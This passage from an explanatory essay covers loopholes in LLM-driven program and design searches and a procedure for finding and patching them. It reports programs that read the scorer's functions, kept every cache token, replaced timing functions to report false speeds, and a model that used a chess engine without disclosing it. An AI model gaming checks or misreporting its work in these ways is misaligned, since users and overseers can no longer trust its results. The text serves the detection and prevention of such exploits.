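With the repairs in place, Brenner and colleagues ran searches under three area limits. The table compares the best designs with the flat panel and the open cube.

| Design | Area limit, as a multiple of the base | Daily energy (mW·h) | Multiple of flat panel's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1012.3 | 1.00 |
| ERA, "high table" | 3 | 2011.8 | 1.99 |
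| Open cube (2012) | 5 | 2265.3 | 2.24 |
| ERA, south-facing cavity | 5 | 2330.5 | 2.30 |
| ERA, "tilted waffle" | 20 | 2314.1 | 2.29 |

The paper gives the size of the box in metres, but yields of a few watt-hours are consistent with a model only centimetres wide, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute figures.

The high table has upright walls to the east and west and a flat roof. It has 40% less panel area than the open cube but collects 89% as much energy. The cavity is open to the south, with a dividing wall down the middle, and beats the open cube by 2.9%. The waffle is a dense grid in which some walls tilt 19° to match the angle of the noon sun.

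The result for the 20× limit is lower than the one for 5×, even though any design that uses at most five times the base area also satisfies the 20× limit. The search could use up to 50 panels, and the cavity design needs only 20. Even if it had to use all 50, the search could have split the cavity's panels into smaller ones. The 20× search therefore missed a better design that its rules allowed.

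Brenner and colleagues interpret the lower result as a hint of a physical ceiling, because tightly packed panels shade one another. Shading explains why the waffle is no better than the cavity, but not why the search returned the waffle. A ceiling certainly exists, since the cavity already reaches about 89% of the energy that the rough calculation allows. Starting the 20× search from the cavity design could test whether extra area helps at all, because the search could then only match or improve on that design.

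The 3× search may also have stopped too soon, since its best design appeared at node 188 of 200. The 2.9% lead over the open cube was calculated for one sunny day in June, using the same simulator that the search had already exploited, and the paper reports no tests of the new designs in a second simulator or with a physical model. All three researchers worked on ERA. Their study clearly shows that people can find and repair loopholes between searches, but a single case from the system's developers can't show how reliably the method works.

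### A score cutoff in CloudCast

In the CloudCast task, a program has to plan data transfers between cloud providers at the lowest cost. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) used it in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, which compares ways of having a language model improve earlier solutions. They read some of the resulting programs and found that a few looked for the scorer's own functions while running, used them to try out several plans, and returned the best one, instead of planning from the information provided.

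The score was 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, equivalent to a cost of $99. The exploits typically scored above 0.015, equivalent to a cost below about $66, so the team discarded every program that scored above 0.015.

A genuine program that cut the cost by slightly more than a third would also score above 0.015, so the rule would discard the kind of advance people hope to get from such a search. The rule also keeps any exploit that scores below the cutoff. The team applied it after the searches had finished, so exploits may already have served as starting points for later programs.

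For a study that compares search methods, the cutoff is a defensible way to keep a few absurd scores from distorting the results. But someone who wanted to use the best program would do better to run each candidate in a separate process that can't reach the scorer's functions. This would close the loophole at every score without discarding genuine improvements.

### A program that was supposed to discard data

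While a language model writes, it keeps intermediate results for every token of the prompt in memory. This store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself when the prompt is long. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for a program that discards most of the cache with as little harm to the answers as possible. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary search that, like MCTS, builds new programs from old ones that scored well.

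Two runs produced programs that scored 95.6 when they were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with the full cache. Poudel and colleagues found this suspiciously close, so they listed the tokens each program had kept and found that it had kept all of them. Each program was supposed to rank the tokens and return only the top of the list, but an edit by the language model had removed the few characters that shortened the list, and the scorer didn't count the tokens returned. The edit may have been an ordinary programming mistake, but the search promoted the result because it scored so well.

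The team added a check on the number of tokens, repaired the line in both programs and scored them again. One got 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the paper's recommended policy. The low scores make sense because as long as a program keeps every token, its ranking of the tokens doesn't affect the score, so the search has no way to improve the ranking.

The same fault came back in a longer run. By then, comments in the code marked the part the model was allowed to edit, and the line that cut the list was outside that part. But the standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them. At step 1,264, a program that kept every token replaced a legitimate program from step 1,073, which had scored 90.7, as the best in the run. Poudel and colleagues reported the legitimate program as the result and proposed a change of about ten lines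 to make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers.

Mathematicians have had similar experiences with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) follows 11 of them through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One found that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Before each search, an AI critic looked for weaknesses that had led to earlier exploits. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared regularly during the search.

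### A procedure for finding and repairing loopholes

These cases suggest a procedure that works for most searches:

1. Turn each constraint into a check, and run it outside the code that the search can edit.
2. Set aside a final test that the search never uses.
3. Run a short search and inspect the best solutions, especially after a sudden rise in the score.
4. Score the best solutions again with an independent method.
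5. Patch the cause of each loophole, and make sure that solutions known to be valid still pass.
6. Run the search again from the start.

For the delivery vans in the previous section, one check would add up the weight in each van and another would confirm that every route ends at the depot. A plan that fails either check should count as invalid rather than lose points, because a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. Poudel and colleagues adopted this rule after their first exploit.

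A search also needs to isolate the candidate from the scorer. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, found a fault in KernelBench, a set of tests for such programs. The test software ran a correct reference program immediately before the candidate, and the candidate's output could be stored in the same memory. A candidate that computed only part of the answer could then pass, because the rest was left over from the reference. Running the candidate first solved the problem.

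Checks can't catch violations of a rule nobody wrote down, such as the rule that panels need support. Even when a rule is written down, the check for it can be too weak. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and saw it exploit checks that tested only separate points when a condition had to hold everywhere. For example, a function that must be positive everywhere may pass at a thousand points and still be negative between two of them. The connectivity check for solar panels has a similar weakness, since it would pass a heavy panel that touches its neighbour at a single corner.

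A final test on new cases helps when a solution has adapted to the cases that the search uses. For the vans, the test could use a month of real orders that the search has never processed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting exploits in programming, uses hidden tests in this way, along with human review, model judges and checks for edited test files. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may be an exploit, or it may just have a bug.

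The final test will miss the loophole if it has the same blind spot as the scorer. For example, a design with floating panels would still pass if the final test changed only the day of the year. The test can also reject valid work. To guard against this, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used model judges to look for hidden tests that depend on assumptions the task doesn't support. If the final test leads to a patch and a new search, it has influenced that search, so the next round needs new cases.

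### Inspecting and rescoring the winners

Inspection should begin with the solution rather than the code, which may be more than a thousand lines long. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* relied mostly on score charts and pictures of what the programs had constructed. A drawing of the solar panels would immediately show that some of them float. If the score has jumped, comparing the new program with its parent makes the cause easier to find, because the change between them is often small, as in the KV cache example, where it was a few characters.

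A score close to a known limit deserves the same attention as a jump. Neither proves there is a loophole, since a real discovery may also raise the score suddenly. Checking only these cases misses loopholes that were there from the beginning, because they cause no jump, and those that add only a little. For example, a 2.9% gain in a solar design wouldn't stand out on a chart. So it makes sense to also inspect a few randomly chosen solutions.

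When there are too many solutions for people to read, a second model can review them. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) have a separate agent examine every program after scoring. Programs that it flags can't be used to generate new ones, so a single exploit can't take over the search. More capable models produced exploits more often on the one geometry problem they used.

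Automated reviewers can be fairly accurate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the automatic labels agreed with human judgement in 94% of the flagged cases, and all three errors were borderline. People who read 50 unflagged runs found no exploits, though up to 6% of such runs could still contain them. A reviewer inside the search has a further weakness. It becomes part of the scorer, so the exploits it misses keep becoming more common even as the search eliminates those it recognises.

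Rescoring helps most when the second method has different weaknesses from the first. The sliver designs depended on one simulator's rounding, so a simulator that traces light differently would probably have scored them much lower. Georgiev and colleagues had another AI system derive formulas for the sizes of some of AlphaEvolve's constructions, and compared the formulas with sizes they had computed directly. In one case they also obtained a formal proof in Lean.

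The earlier record holder has to go through the same test as the new winner. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) examines a search for the largest solid that can move through a winding three-dimensional corridor. Scores for the same path ranged from 1.76 to 1.82, depending only on how finely the program divided space and motion. That difference of about 3% is as large as the cavity's lead over the open cube.

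Two independent methods can still share an assumption. Most simulations of sunlight leave out gravity, so a second one would have accepted the floating panels too. A small drop in the winner's score under the second method is normal, since top scores are partly luck. A large drop, or one that affects a whole family of related solutions, is better evidence of an exploit.

### Patching and starting again

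A good patch removes the cause of the high score. The token count did this for the KV cache, whereas the CloudCast cutoff only removed the most obvious results. Running the new scorer on trusted solutions after each patch can reveal mistakes in it. For example, if the connectivity check had rejected the open cube, it would have been wrong.

Patches address only the loopholes that somebody has found. ERA produced the slivers after the team had dealt with the floating panels. A second or third round of patching is normal, because removing the highest-scoring exploit leaves the next one at the top. Many AlphaEvolve users planned for this by launching a short exploratory run first and restarting with a modified version. Short runs take little computation but can miss rare loopholes.

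Repairing the winning program and continuing from there leaves the old scores in the tree, and the search may have neglected or deleted branches that didn't use the exploit. If branches share notes, the notes may include advice to use it. The repaired program may also keep little of its original score, as happened with the one that scored 27.0 after its repair.

If a new search would take too much compute, one can rescore all the saved nodes, delete the invalid ones along with their descendants, and recalculate the values and visit counts. This recovers the valid work, but not the rounds used up by the exploit. A new search may miss a loophole that is still there, so even three searches without an exploit don't prove that the scorer is sound.

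### Loophole or discovery?

Some exploits are easy to classify because they produce programs nobody would want. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 replaced the timing functions, so they reported speeds they hadn't achieved.

The largest group, with 259 submissions, is harder to judge. These programs calculated with lower precision than the task called for, then converted the result back. They really were faster, and their answers were close enough to pass validation. They break the rules if the specification requires a certain precision, but they are legitimate optimisations if it only limits the error in the answer.

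One side of the argument blames the specification. People run a search because they hope for solutions they wouldn't have thought of, and a solution that satisfies every written rule has done what they asked. Hoang (2026) defends a version of this view in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. Hoang repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess as a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it in its final output. When Hoang changed the wording to "your own reasoning", the model used the engine in only 1 of 10 games. Hoang concludes that failing to infer an unstated rule should be kept separate from knowingly breaking a stated one.

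In a reply to the post, Brendan Long objects that a system is dangerous if it needs such precise wording. An experimenter can try many phrasings and see which works, but someone using the system in practice has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. Hoang's first definition of "your own ability" already stopped the model from using the engine in all five games, so the wording didn't have to be especially clever. But Hoang wrote it after the exploit had been found, an advantage that a user with a new task doesn't have.

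Both points are reasonable. Hoang's distinction matters for judging the model's behaviour, while Long is concerned with whether people can rely on the result. Someone running a search usually cares about reliability, because an overloaded van is no more useful if the instructions left out the weight limit.

A practical way to decide is to ask whether the gain would remain outside the scorer. The slivers' extra energy would disappear in real sunlight. A cache policy that keeps every token saves no memory. The CloudCast programs depended on functions that a real transfer system might not have. However, a program with its own accurate cost estimates could use the same strategy legitimately. The low-precision programs really are faster, so the answer depends on how much error the user can tolerate.

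Some of the designs with floating panels might be buildable if poles were added. Many car parks have solar roofs on thin poles, but the simulator could not represent a pole, so such a roof could only appear in it as panels in mid-air. The connectivity check excludes these designs together with the impossible ones. That may be right for a study of structures made entirely of panels, but somebody planning a real roof might want to look at the excluded designs again.

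*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, counts an attempt as an exploit only if the agent's own commands show that purpose. It records ambiguous cases separately, and its published data include eleven that it didn't count as exploits. Someone running a search can likewise set doubtful solutions aside and ask the person who needs the result whether they would be acceptable. The next search can then use the answer. If poles are acceptable, for instance, the simulator can include them as thin objects that cast shadows and cost money.
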